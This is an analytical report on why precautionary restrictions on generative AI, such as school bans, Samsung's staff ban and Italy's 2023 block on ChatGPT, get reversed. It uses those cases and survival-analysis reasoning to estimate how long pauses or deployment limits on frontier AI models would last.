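# Why precautionary restrictions on AI are reversed, and how long limits on frontier AI would last

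## What was restricted, and the explanations on offer

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, lifted the block that May, and in September 2026 barred students up to eighth grade from generative AI for a year. Samsung Electronics barred staff from generative AI tools in May 2023 and kept the ban for about three years.

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months schools, employers and governments were banning it. Many of those bans soon ended. Their history is relevant to how long a government or company would keep to a decision to stop developing the most capable AI models, or to limit who could use them.

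New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT, citing harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's content, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Samsung banned it after engineers uploaded internal source code, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The company worried that data on outside servers would be hard to delete and might reach other users. Both bans were precautionary restrictions, which are bans or limits that someone imposes because they fear a harm, before anyone knows its size.

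The idea has a legal form in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000) allows authorities to act once they have identified a potentially dangerous effect that science cannot yet measure with enough certainty. They should keep a measure while the evidence remains incomplete or inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society, and should review it periodically. A measure can therefore end because of better evidence or a new judgement about acceptable risk, and the Commission calls that judgement a political responsibility. Reversing a measure may be part of how precaution is meant to work, and is not in itself an admission of error.

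The Commission was writing about the environment and about human, animal and plant health. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the reasoning to AI, citing European judgments such as one on a toxic solvent. It argues that the precautionary principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could do irreversible damage. School districts and electronics companies don't need the principle to block a website.

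### Users, suppliers, pauses and limits

A user-side restriction bars some people from using a service that remains available to everyone else. New York's first block was a mild example. Students could still reach ChatGPT from their own devices and networks, Chalkbeat noted, and schools could ask for access. The schools chancellor pointed out that YouTube, Netflix and Roblox were in the same restricted category (Banks, in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*). Samsung was stricter and warned staff that they could be fired for breaking its security guideline, Carrier Management (2023) reported.

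A supplier-side restriction stops the maker from building or offering the system. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the European guidelines, gives two examples: stopping distribution and ordering a product off the market. According to the summary, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives, but under the precautionary principle an authority may require the producer to show that there is no danger. Who bears the burden of proof could greatly affect how long a restriction lasts. If the maker has to prove safety, the restriction can stand until someone does so, whereas a restriction that depends on the authority proving danger is open to challenge as soon as a court or a new minister asks for the evidence.

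This section covers two kinds of restriction on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A pause halts the training or development of models beyond some level of capability. A deployment limit restricts who may use a finished model, or for what, while development continues. Because the model already exists under a deployment limit, its makers keep learning what it can do, and loosening the limit gives people access at once. When a pause ends, nobody gets a new model until a training run finishes.

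*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long international halt that would permit some work, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, and more as understanding improved. Such a halt would loosen gradually, so people could reasonably disagree about when it ended.

### How a restriction ends

A reversal is the end or substantial loosening of a restriction. The simplest form is repeal, as when New York City's public schools lifted their first block on ChatGPT outright on 18 May 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023), about 135 days after imposing it.

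A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it, so expiry needs no decision. The city's 2026 moratorium has such an end date, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "by design a finite one-year policy" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). If it lapses in 2027, that alone will be weak evidence that the city lost its resolve. Renewal would be more informative. A coalition of educators, parents, students and others is to recommend what should follow (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026).

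Conditional lifting happens when the restricted party does what the authority asked, as when Italy's data-protection authority let ChatGPT return after 29 days in 2023. Samsung's restriction was also conditional, but the company set the condition itself. The restriction was to last until headquarters had prepared security measures. It is harder to tell whether Samsung met this condition or changed its mind. The reasons it gave in June 2026 were flexibility for employees and faster adoption of AI, as Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*.

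A ban may also give way to narrower rules, typically a list of approved tools, users or purposes. Samsung's case also partly fits this pattern, because its device division allowed three named services.

Under quiet non-enforcement, a rule stays on the books but nobody acts on it. This does not count as a reversal because no one can date it, but it can make a ban as ineffective as repeal would. Researchers who rely on announcements will record the ban as still in force and overstate how long bans last. To catch the error, they have to measure behaviour, especially shadow use, which is the use of AI tools that an employer or school has forbidden or not approved.

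### Six explanations and what they predict

Banks attributed New York's first reversal to a recognition that fear had led people to overlook what the technology could do for students and teachers. He added that many of the city's educators were already using AI and teaching about it. On this account, people ban a tool before they know its value, then lift the ban as experience shows that it is useful. A deployment limit on a frontier model would then erode as its permitted users showed what it was good for. A pause should hold better, because people would not miss a model they had never used.

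Experience can also count against a tool, and if visible benefits end bans, their absence should bring bans back. Estonia gave upper-secondary students a version of ChatGPT built for education. According to Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026), teachers reported saving 1.8 hours a week on administrative work, but 73.4% of them agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning. Mamdani defended the new moratorium by saying that he had yet to see a study showing benefits for younger students, apart from industry-sponsored research.

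A less flattering explanation is that nobody could enforce the bans. A school controls its own network but has little say over a phone at home. Once officials see that a ban mostly stops obedient students, they lose nothing by repealing it. Frontier development looks easier to police because it is concentrated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that most of it takes place in the United States. If the school bans ended because they were poorly enforced, they are a bad guide to a pause, which could last as long as the forbidden work remained easy to detect. A deployment limit would be easier to enforce than a school ban and harder than a pause. The developer can turn customers away but has less control over what approved customers do with the results.

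Perhaps the restrictions ended because the restricted party met the conditions. If so, the length of a frontier limit would depend almost entirely on how hard its condition was to meet. A company can write a privacy notice in weeks, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a halt that would end only when humanity had justified confidence that advanced AI development would not cause catastrophe. The paper predicts that this would take years or decades of focused effort. A halt with such a hard condition might end for some other reason long before anyone met it.

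Research on economic sanctions gives that worry some support. Sanctions are also restrictions that one party maintains while it waits for another to comply. In *Ending Economic Coercion*, Krustev and Morgan (2011) found that the longer sanctions last, the less bargaining matters to ending them and the more domestic political realignment does. If AI limits follow the same pattern, those lifted because their conditions were met should be lifted early, and a limit that survives its first months is more likely to end through a change in politics. The comparison may well not hold, since sanctions aim to coerce a foreign state.

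Another possible explanation is that the decision-makers changed. A rule that only forbids things is easy for a successor to lift because there is nothing to dismantle, and new leaders often want to set themselves apart from their predecessors. If this explanation is right, how long a limit on frontier AI lasts would depend more on elections and appointments than on the technology, and a lifted limit could return. In New York, Mamdani and a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, brought restrictions back, as this explanation would predict. But a change of leadership doesn't explain why the first block ended, because Banks was chancellor both when it began and when it ended.

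The sanctions literature is also divided on this point. McGillivray and Stam (2004), in *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, analysed 47 sanctions episodes and found that a change of leader strongly affected how long sanctions lasted in nondemocratic states but was unrelated to duration in democracies. A leader can change without the coalition realigning, so this finding may be compatible with Krustev and Morgan's, but it is a reason not to expect every election to end a limit.

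Competition is another explanation for reversals. A restriction that does not bind rivals puts whoever imposed it at a growing disadvantage, provided that the rivals gain from what it forbids. Samsung's co-chief executive Roh Tae-moon presented the 2026 opening as a way to make the device division more competitive. The pressure on a school district is weaker, although Banks did appeal to the jobs that students would later have to fill. If the same holds for frontier AI, a pause by one company or country would last about as long as its lead, or as long as its leaders believed in that lead, whereas a pause that bound every serious developer could last much longer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* follows this logic in its proposals. A short pause could be domestic, because most frontier development is in one country, while the long moratorium would be global.

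Reversals may also seem more common than they are, because a short ban makes news when it begins and again when it ends, while a lasting ban makes news once and is then forgotten. New York's first block had "sparked over 1,000 news articles" by the time Banks lifted it, which helps make it the example that comes to mind. If news coverage partly explains the pattern, the famous reversals are weak evidence about frontier AI, and limits could last a good deal longer than those cases suggest.

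Several of these explanations can be true together, and they leave different traces.

| Explanation | What the case records should show | Expected length of a frontier limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits became visible | Officials cite good experience; bans return where benefits fail to appear | Short for a finished model, longer for a pause |
| Nobody could enforce the ban | Heavy shadow use before the ban ends | Long, while development is easy to detect |
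| The restricted party met the conditions | A stated demand, then compliance, then lifting | As long as the condition takes to meet |
| Rivals remained free | Shared bans outlast solitary ones | Short for one country or company, long for all |
| Decision-makers changed | Endings cluster after elections and appointments | Until the next change, with a possible return |
| The pattern is partly an illusion | Complete lists contain many bans that quietly survive | Longer than the famous cases suggest |

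### Why unended cases matter

Any claim that AI bans end "quickly" depends on how one treats bans that have not ended. If a restriction is still in force at the time of counting, only its minimum duration is known. Statisticians call such a case censored, and *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial on cancer studies, warns that censored times are shorter than the true ones. For example, when Samsung's device division opened to outside AI tools in June 2026, its chip division still had no date for doing so. The year-long moratoria that New York and Los Angeles adopted around the start of September 2026 were only about three months old at the beginning of December.

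Leaving out bans that are still running, or treating them as though they had ended on the day of the count, makes bans look shorter than they are. Suppose three bans ended after 30, 135 and 1,100 days, and two more are still running after 90 and 600 days. The median is 135 days whether the running bans are left out or treated as finished.

The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each unended case for as long as somebody has observed it. On day 30, four of the five bans survive. The ban with only 90 days behind it then leaves the count without registering as an ending. On day 135, two of the remaining three survive, so the estimated share still in force is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%. More than half of the bans outlast day 135, and the estimated median jumps to 1,100 days. (A jump that size is also a warning about how little five cases can settle.)

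The effect is smaller in a large sample, but it remains. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated 1,000 cases, about 31% of them censored, with a true median of 25 time units. Leaving out the censored cases gave a median of 22.06, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes them, was 25.09.

The problem is worse when a sample contains only endings, as any list of "reversed AI bans" does. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains why, using deaths from COVID-19. Among people who had died by 5 April 2020, anyone whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died within about two weeks, because slower deaths had not yet happened. Similarly, a list of reversed ChatGPT bans compiled in June 2023 could not have included one longer than about seven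 months, because ChatGPT was no older than that. The distortion can be large. In one early set of 65 COVID-19 cases, correcting for it raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days, according to *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*.

Seaman and colleagues show, however, that correction has a limit. When the observation period is shorter than the longest durations, researchers cannot use a sample of endings to estimate what share of cases will outlast that period, unless they assume the shape of the missing part of the distribution. For bans on ChatGPT, the period was four years in December 2026. Researchers can use a list of ended bans to describe how the endings fell within those four years, but not to determine whether one ban in ten or one in two will still be in place after a decade.

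## School and university bans of 2023 and the new bans of 2026

New York's first block on ChatGPT, in January 2023, is a well-known example of a reversed AI ban, but it was weaker than its fame suggests. It covered only school networks and devices, and a school could have it lifted on request. Banks, then schools chancellor, wrote that educators' concerns and the potential for misuse had prompted the block. He also wrote that it had let principals and teachers use the tool "while also signaling fear and risk". If so, much of the block's effect was as a warning, which Banks withdrew in May.

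Banks gave his reasons in an op-ed on 18 May 2023, the day he lifted the block. His department had talked to technology executives about what their products might do for schools, and had consulted the city's teachers, many of whom already taught about AI through the Computer Science for All programme. He described a Queens middle school where students debated prejudice in AI systems, asked ChatGPT questions and researched whether its answers were accurate. Their teachers were trying it for personalised lesson plans and grading. Banks cited students' future jobs and argued that schools should spread the benefits of AI fairly so that social gaps did not widen. He promised teachers a toolkit for class discussions, examples of successful use and a repository where schools could share their findings.

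Banks cited no measured results on learning, and four and a half months was hardly long enough to collect any. He consulted companies with products to sell and teachers, many of whom already liked the technology, so he probably heard more about benefits than about harm. The op-ed fits the explanation that bans end when benefits become visible, but these benefits were visible mainly to people who had looked for them. Banks did not mention that students could get around the block with a phone, but a chancellor has little reason to bring that up, so we can't infer from the omission whether weak enforcement played a part.

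Lifting the block was also a small step, because schools could already get ChatGPT by asking. The repeal changed the default and the tone more than what a determined teacher could do. This is one reason to be careful about treating New York's 135-day block as typical of how long stricter bans would last.

### Los Angeles, Seattle and the Australian states

Los Angeles replaced its ban with narrower rules, whereas New York simply repealed its own. The Los Angeles ban began in December 2022, before New York's, but its end is harder to date. In August 2023, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho said the district was looking into a more permissive policy, which suggests that the ban lasted at least eight months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In March 2024, the district launched its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts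 Moratorium on Student AI Use*). By the summer of 2026, students aged 13 or over could use approved generative AI tools once they had taken a course in digital citizenship and reviewed the district's policy on responsible use (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland also banned ChatGPT around January 2023. Mills Rodrigo writes that the bans of that winter didn't last, but gives a reversal date only for New York. Counting only bans with a firm end date would exclude Seattle and probably Los Angeles, leaving New York's short ban to represent the whole group. The group was also small, since most American school districts had avoided banning AI, according to Mills Rodrigo.

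In Australia, by contrast, governments decided for whole public school systems. In 2023 every state and territory except South Australia barred generative AI from public schools. The federal education minister, Jason Clare, then announced that the ban might end the following year, once a draft framework had dealt with plagiarism, cheating and the effects on learning, according to The Educator's *Why the ChatGPT ban in public schools is being reversed*. A national framework later replaced most of the bans.

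Private schools were prominent in the argument. Many of their students were free to use ChatGPT in class, for example to compare its text with their own, and some people worried that public school students would fall behind. Lucinda McKnight, a researcher at Deakin University, warned that schools which left such tools out of English teaching would put their students at a disadvantage in later study and at work. The bans covered only some of the country's students, and parents could see that students at nearby schools were exempt. This is the clearest school example of how a restriction weakens when rivals remain free.

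When Clare spoke, South Australia had just begun an eight-week trial, in high schools, of a version of ChatGPT that it had built with Microsoft to be safe for education. The Educator reported that other ministers received the idea warmly. The trial's results cannot have influenced Clare so early, but the prospect of a safer product made it possible to end the ban without denying the worries behind it. Australia tied the lifting of its bans to a framework. New York instead lifted its block before writing most of the rules, and that order matters for what followed there.

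### Universities and the problem of detection

Most leading American universities have avoided a single campus-wide rule. The EDU Ledger's *Why Schools Are Rolling Back AI Access* summarises a 2025 study, in the *International Journal of Educational Technology in Higher Education*, of the guidelines on generative AI at the top 50 universities in the United States. Guidance at 47 of them (94%) urged faculty to set and communicate clear expectations. Instructors could usually decide whether to permit, restrict or prohibit AI for a given assignment. The study covered documents from elite institutions, so it doesn't show how many instructors actually prohibit AI or what smaller colleges do.

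Some faculties are much stricter than their universities. The law school at the University of California, Berkeley, forbids students to use AI to conceptualise, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit any work they submit for credit. Columbia Law School's policy for 2026–27 has no blanket ban. Students may use AI as a learning aid or to test ideas, but they may not have it do the legal analysis that an assignment is meant to assess, and they generally may not use it in examinations.

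Reversals of these rules are hard to count. A rule for one course lasts a term, and the instructor can tighten or drop it without telling anyone outside the classroom. Thousands of these small bans may begin and end each year without an announcement for journalists to report. If many are still in place, as Berkeley's is, the cases that made headlines overstate how readily educators gave up on banning AI.

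Bans are harder to enforce at universities than at schools, because university students do so much of their work out of sight. Many institutions hoped that software could recognise AI-written text, but detectors have performed poorly in tests. In 2023, Stanford researchers tried seven popular detectors on essays that non-native English speakers had written without AI, and on average the detectors attributed 61.3% of the essays to AI. The EDU Ledger also describes two recent papers. One compared four detectors, found large differences in how well they identified AI-written text and text of mixed authorship, and concluded that a detector should never be the only evidence in a high-stakes decision. The other tested 13 systems on student assignments, theses and code, and found systematic failures.

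Suppose that 100 non-native speakers hand in essays, that 20 of them used AI, and that the detector catches all 20. At the Stanford error rate of 61.3%, it would also flag about 49 of the 80 honest students, so 71% of the 69 accused students would be innocent. A university that relied on such a tool would do more harm to honest students than to cheats, though detectors have changed since 2023 and the error rate for other students may be far lower.

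What survives is mostly what someone can watch. An examination takes place in a room, at a set time, often with an invigilator, and a ban on AI there needs no detector. For coursework, many teachers have turned to designing tasks that students have to do themselves. This is better evidence for the enforcement explanation than anything in the New York record, since the same institutions, with the same worries about cheating, kept the prohibition where they could police it and loosened it where they could not. (It isn't conclusive. Examinations are also where unaided performance matters most, so universities have a second reason to keep AI out.)

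### The restrictions of 2026

Norway acted first, when Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced a near ban on generative AI for younger pupils on 19 June 2026 (South China Morning Post, *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils*, 2026). From the end of August, schools had to keep the tools from children aged 6 to 13 and let those aged 14 to 16 use them only under a teacher's supervision (Stan, *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*, 2026). Støre worried that children would skip the basic steps of learning to read, write and do arithmetic. Lahiri compares his reasons with New York's in *Before New York City, Norway had already banned AI in schools*.

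New York's path was less direct. In March 2026 the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, issued guidance modelled on a traffic light. It barred educators from using AI to decide grades, discipline or special education plans, but gave most student use a "yellow light", which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents objected that this was vague. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reported that thousands signed a petition for a moratorium. In June Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". He told principals to stop buying software until the city had new rules.

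Those rules came on 2 September, and *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (Hidalgo, 2026) describes them in detail. For one year the city bars all software with student-facing generative AI from preschool through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the system. High schools may pilot five vetted tools under a trained educator, with no more than 50,000 students in all and five classes per school. Every high school student gets two 45-minute lessons a year on AI. The rules exempt assistive technology, students learning English, career programmes such as computer science, some assessments, and centrally approved products such as e-books and coding software. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, translate and write messages, but not to grade, to decide whether a student moves up or graduates, or to counsel a student in crisis.

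The policy bars students in every grade from using companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. According to Hidalgo, it also bars ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade. It is therefore broader than the usual description, a ban through eighth grade. If 600,000 students are two-thirds of the total, about 300,000 remain in high school, and the pilots have room for one in six of them. The rest can't use general-purpose chatbots on the school network, just as students couldn't use ChatGPT on it in January 2023.

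Enforcement will be harder this time because the rule covers a category of software, including AI features inside products that schools already use. The city said it was disabling such features in 38 programs. Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC’s new AI ban and screen time limits* (2026) reported that eight days before classes began, the city had not named the programs, explained how much AI it would allow in a product, or said how it would enforce the policy. In ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students through 8th* (2026), Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers, argued that the city should start with the companies so that schools would not have to work out afterwards whether their software complied.

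Los Angeles announced its own moratorium later the same day, which surprised even district officials. It covers every grade but applies only to the district's devices, and it runs for the 2026–27 school year while a new committee drafts recommendations. Teachers keep their access. Mills Rodrigo puts the number of students at 378,000, while the Associated Press puts it at half a million.

| | Students without access | Who keeps some access | Stated duration |
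|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Ages 6 to 13 | Ages 14 to 16, with a teacher supervising | No end date reported |
| New York City | Preschool through eighth grade; most high school students for general chatbots | Up to 50,000 high school students in pilots; teachers for planning and translation | One year |
| Los Angeles | All grades, on district devices | Teachers | The 2026–27 school year |

The Los Angeles moratorium took AI away from teenagers, whom Norway and New York treat more leniently. Officially, it changed nothing for children under 13, who had no access to the approved tools before September. If the case for letting students practise with AI gets stronger as they approach working age, the Los Angeles rule will be the hardest to defend for long.

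### Google's terms

All three restrictions appear to still be in force at the beginning of December 2026. The biggest development since September came from a supplier, Google. In August it had said that it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many of the school students who used Google Classroom, its system for setting and collecting work. On 3 November it said that it would instead switch off Gemini and search by default and let schools turn each one on. But students would lose Google search unless their schools also gave them access to AI tools, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject* (2026). LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* says that Google plans to make the change in January 2027.

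Mayor Zohran Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools. Google replied that it was giving schools more choice, and that its AI features would now guide students through a problem step by step instead of giving them the answer. Chris Phillips, a Google vice president, said search and AI were too deeply integrated to separate. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, did not find that credible and thought the policy broke antitrust law. Alex Bores, a state legislator, pointed out that the search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt out of AI.

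Google still has a strong bargaining position. New York's schools have 1.3 million Chromebooks, the inexpensive laptops that run Google's software, and many teachers assign work through Google Classroom. In *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026), Kelly Clancy, a parent who campaigns for a total ban, says that separating the school system from Google entirely would be incredibly difficult. The city had disabled Gemini and AI Mode, the conversational form of Google search, on the Chromebooks it issued to students. It could not remove AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, and had asked Google to turn it off. Two months into the moratorium, students in the barred grades could still get generative AI text from an ordinary search.

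The Los Angeles school district had removed AI Overview from its devices by Monday 16 November, after parents from a group called Schools Beyond Screens raised the matter at a meeting of the school board's AI committee the previous Friday. The district called the suspension temporary and probably used a third-party tool as a workaround, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly developed plug-ins that do the same. It is unclear whether such tools will work after January, and some districts are considering other search engines.

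This pressure doesn't fit neatly under any of the six explanations. The school ban restricts users, so Google was never its target and had no condition to meet, yet Google can make the ban harder to keep. If New York loosens its moratorium in January, after four months, it will be because the city needed a search engine, regardless of what it has learned about AI and children by then. A deployment limit on a frontier model could fail in the same way once hospitals or government offices depended on software that included the model. That suggests imposing such a limit early. A pause would be less vulnerable to this pressure, though a developer could still threaten to withdraw its older products.

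### Why the bans came back

Officials made little use of the evidence against AI in the classroom that had emerged over the previous three years, including the worries of the Estonian teachers described above. Mamdani complained that he had not seen independent evidence of benefits for younger students. Støre's argument was about how children develop. Norway had recorded a broad fall in test scores before it banned smartphones from schools in 2024, so the fall is weak evidence about chatbots. New York's officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using.

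The burden of proof changed more than the evidence did. In 2023 Banks lifted the first block without showing that ChatGPT helped students learn. By 2026 the technology no longer got the benefit of the doubt, and Mamdani imposed a new block without showing that it harmed students. Lahiri reports that Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, wants to go further and make companies prove that their products are safe and effective and do not encourage cheating. That would turn New York's moratorium into something like the approval rule for medicines, which could last much longer than a year.

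Parents had also organised. Hidalgo, who has written for years about the city's use of algorithms, says that parents forced the policy, and notes that a majority of the City Council had endorsed a pause before the mayor announced one. The AI Moratorium Coalition, made up of teacher, student and parent organisations, had formed only the previous autumn. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher and member, told Mills Rodrigo that the speed of the movement had surprised him. The timing and Samuels's admission about his draft support the campaigners' account, though campaigners have an interest in claiming credit.

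The timing also weakens the explanation that new leaders brought the restrictions back. Mamdani and Samuels were already in office in March, when the city proposed leaving most student use to teachers' judgement, and they announced a moratorium in September. A change of leadership may have been necessary, since another mayor might have waited out the protests, but it was not enough on its own to bring the restrictions back.

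Parents who had won limits on phones and screens had an organisation and a recent victory to build on when they turned to AI. Norway's smartphone ban was two years old, New York State had adopted one in 2025, and Los Angeles had stopped issuing devices to its youngest pupils in June 2026. AI had also become part of the software students already used for school. In 2022 students had to seek out ChatGPT, but in the summer of 2026 Google switched on a chatbot inside the program where many of them collected their homework.

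Finally, the bans in Norway and New York depend on age. This weakens Banks's argument about jobs, which is much more persuasive for a student of 17 than for one of 7. New York's high school students still get lessons about AI, and its career programmes can still use it. Exempting the people with the best claim to an exception reduces opposition to a ban, which should help it last. Some supporters want a wider ban. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, argued that teenagers are especially vulnerable to chatbots because even adults use them as free therapy.

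The new bans therefore have an organised group that would fight to keep them, which the old ones seem to have lacked. Mills Rodrigo expects such opposition to any attempt to repeat the reversals of 2023. Perhaps the most useful lesson here for limits on frontier AI is that their survival may depend on whether anyone outside government is committed to defending them, because there will always be companies that want them gone.

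### Whether 2023 was a correction or a mistake

Banks's op-ed both criticized and defended the first block, though he is often remembered for admitting that it had been a mistake. He wrote of a "knee-jerk fear" that had overlooked the technology's potential, but also that "initial caution was justified" and had since turned into careful examination. If the caution was justified, the block was a sound precaution that ended once the schools knew more, much as the European Commission's guidelines recommend.

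The 2026 policy bans some of the uses of AI he presented as promising. At the middle school he showcased, students asked ChatGPT questions, which the moratorium now prohibits through eighth grade. Teachers there were experimenting with AI to grade papers, which the city now forbids in every school. Other parts of his programme have survived, and teachers still plan lessons with AI while high school students still learn how it works and where it goes wrong. The new rules differ from the January 2023 ban, which blocked one website for everyone, with exceptions granted on request.

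The city seems to have made its weaker decision after the repeal, when it left schools without general rules on AI. Hidalgo describes the March 2026 guidance as the education department's first on AI, so the country's largest school system went almost three years between lifting its block and proposing general rules. Banks had promised resources and a place to share findings, but by 2026 officials still could not say how much AI was in use. The repeal corrected a crude restriction, and the city is now correcting the long period without rules. It might have avoided the second correction if, like Australia, it had written a framework before allowing AI in schools.

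New York's record also shows that a study that tracks a ban only until it first ends can miss its return. The block ended in May 2023 after about 135 days, and the permissive period that followed lasted about 1,200 days before the ban returned. Schools can change their minds like this because blocking a website again is easy. Only some restrictions on frontier AI could be restored as well. A government could resume a pause or withdraw a hosted service, but it could not recall a model that its developer had released for anyone to download.

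It is doubtful that New York's next decision will be better informed. Golin thinks one year is too short for a proper review. The AI Moratorium Coalition is broadly pleased with the policy but complains that it lacks metrics for evaluating the tools. Without metrics, the city will end its moratorium in 2027 with much the same kind of evidence that Banks had in 2023, which was the testimony of teachers who liked the technology and the fears of those who did not.

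## Italy's block on ChatGPT and other data-protection orders

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and within two weeks it gave OpenAI a list of nine conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI met most of them, and Italians had ChatGPT back after 29 days. New York's schools, which had blocked ChatGPT that January, did not tell OpenAI what it could do to end their block.

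Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante Privacy), enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data. The GDPR binds companies rather than their customers, so the block on ChatGPT was a supplier-side restriction. In 2023 it was about as close as any government came to taking a leading model off the market. But it limited only deployment, and only in Italy, so OpenAI could go on training models and serving users elsewhere.

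### From a bug to a block

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later fined OpenAI, gives the fullest account. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and wrote to everyone the bug might have affected, including 440 people in Italy. It reported the breach to Ireland's authority because it was about to open a subsidiary there. It assumed that the Irish authority would pass the report on, but the Garante learned of the breach from the press.

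Ten days after the breach, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. Stanzione objected that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. He also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing kept out children under 13, although the service was meant for older users.

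Stanzione barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, but he did not order anyone to block the website. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI closed off Italian access itself and had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). The stop was to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). It was therefore conditional from the first day, though nobody yet knew what would count as compliance.

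The urgency puzzled some lawyers. Stanzione had signed the order alone, under a procedure for cases too pressing to wait for the authority's other members, who ratified it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quotes, complained that the order gave no reasons for the exceptional haste. He had a point, because all four objections had applied since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier and OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The breach drew the Garante's attention to ChatGPT, but none of the nine conditions the Garante then set for OpenAI dealt with security.

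### The nine conditions

OpenAI asked the Garante for a meeting on 3 April, and they met by video two days later. On 6 and 7 April OpenAI wrote that it would cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the block. After hearing what OpenAI was prepared to do, the Garante set nine conditions. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists them and cites the company's willingness to take concrete measures as a reason for reconsidering the block. The Garante published the conditions on 12 April in a press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven, and the block would end as soon as it did. The other two were due later.

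| The Garante's condition | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how their data train the models | Published a privacy policy and a help page on training | Met |
| 2. Let people object to training on data obtained from third parties | Added an online form for Europeans | Met |
| 3. Let people correct false data about themselves or, if that is impossible, erase it | Said it was still researching correction; took requests by form and email | Erasure on offer, correction unsolved |
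| 4. Show the privacy notice before registration, and to existing users on their return | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and a welcome window for existing users | Met |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; cite consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest | Met, validity undecided |
| 6. Let users opt out of training | Added an opt-out form | Met |
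| 7. Turn away minors, going by the age they declare | Turned away under-13s; admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed | Looser than the condition |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age checks by 31 May and start them by 30 September | Submitted options on 31 May; chose a contractor, Yoti, on 29 September | On time |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main media by 15 May, agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement | Rejected |

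ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 17 days after the Garante set the terms. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that OpenAI had last updated its privacy notice only the day before. The firm also observed that the Garante had become much friendlier, and wondered whether criticism of the block was part of the reason.

The Garante lifted its block conditionally, but the age gate suggests that it accepted slightly less than it had asked for. Its order called for a gate that would exclude minors, and OpenAI built one that let a 14-year-old in by ticking a box. The later condition on age checks allowed minors with parental consent, so OpenAI may have applied that more lenient rule early.

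The two conditions due after ChatGPT's return had mixed results. OpenAI hired Yoti, an age-verification company that accepted an identity document, a small credit-card authorisation or a selfie, from which software estimated age with an average error of 1.79 years. The information campaign did not satisfy the Garante. On 15 May *La Repubblica* ran an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and two newspapers carried notices about ChatGPT. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not cleared any of this with it. OpenAI offered to add radio and television messages. In June the Garante told the company that its plans fell below expectations and refused to let it use the Garante's logo.

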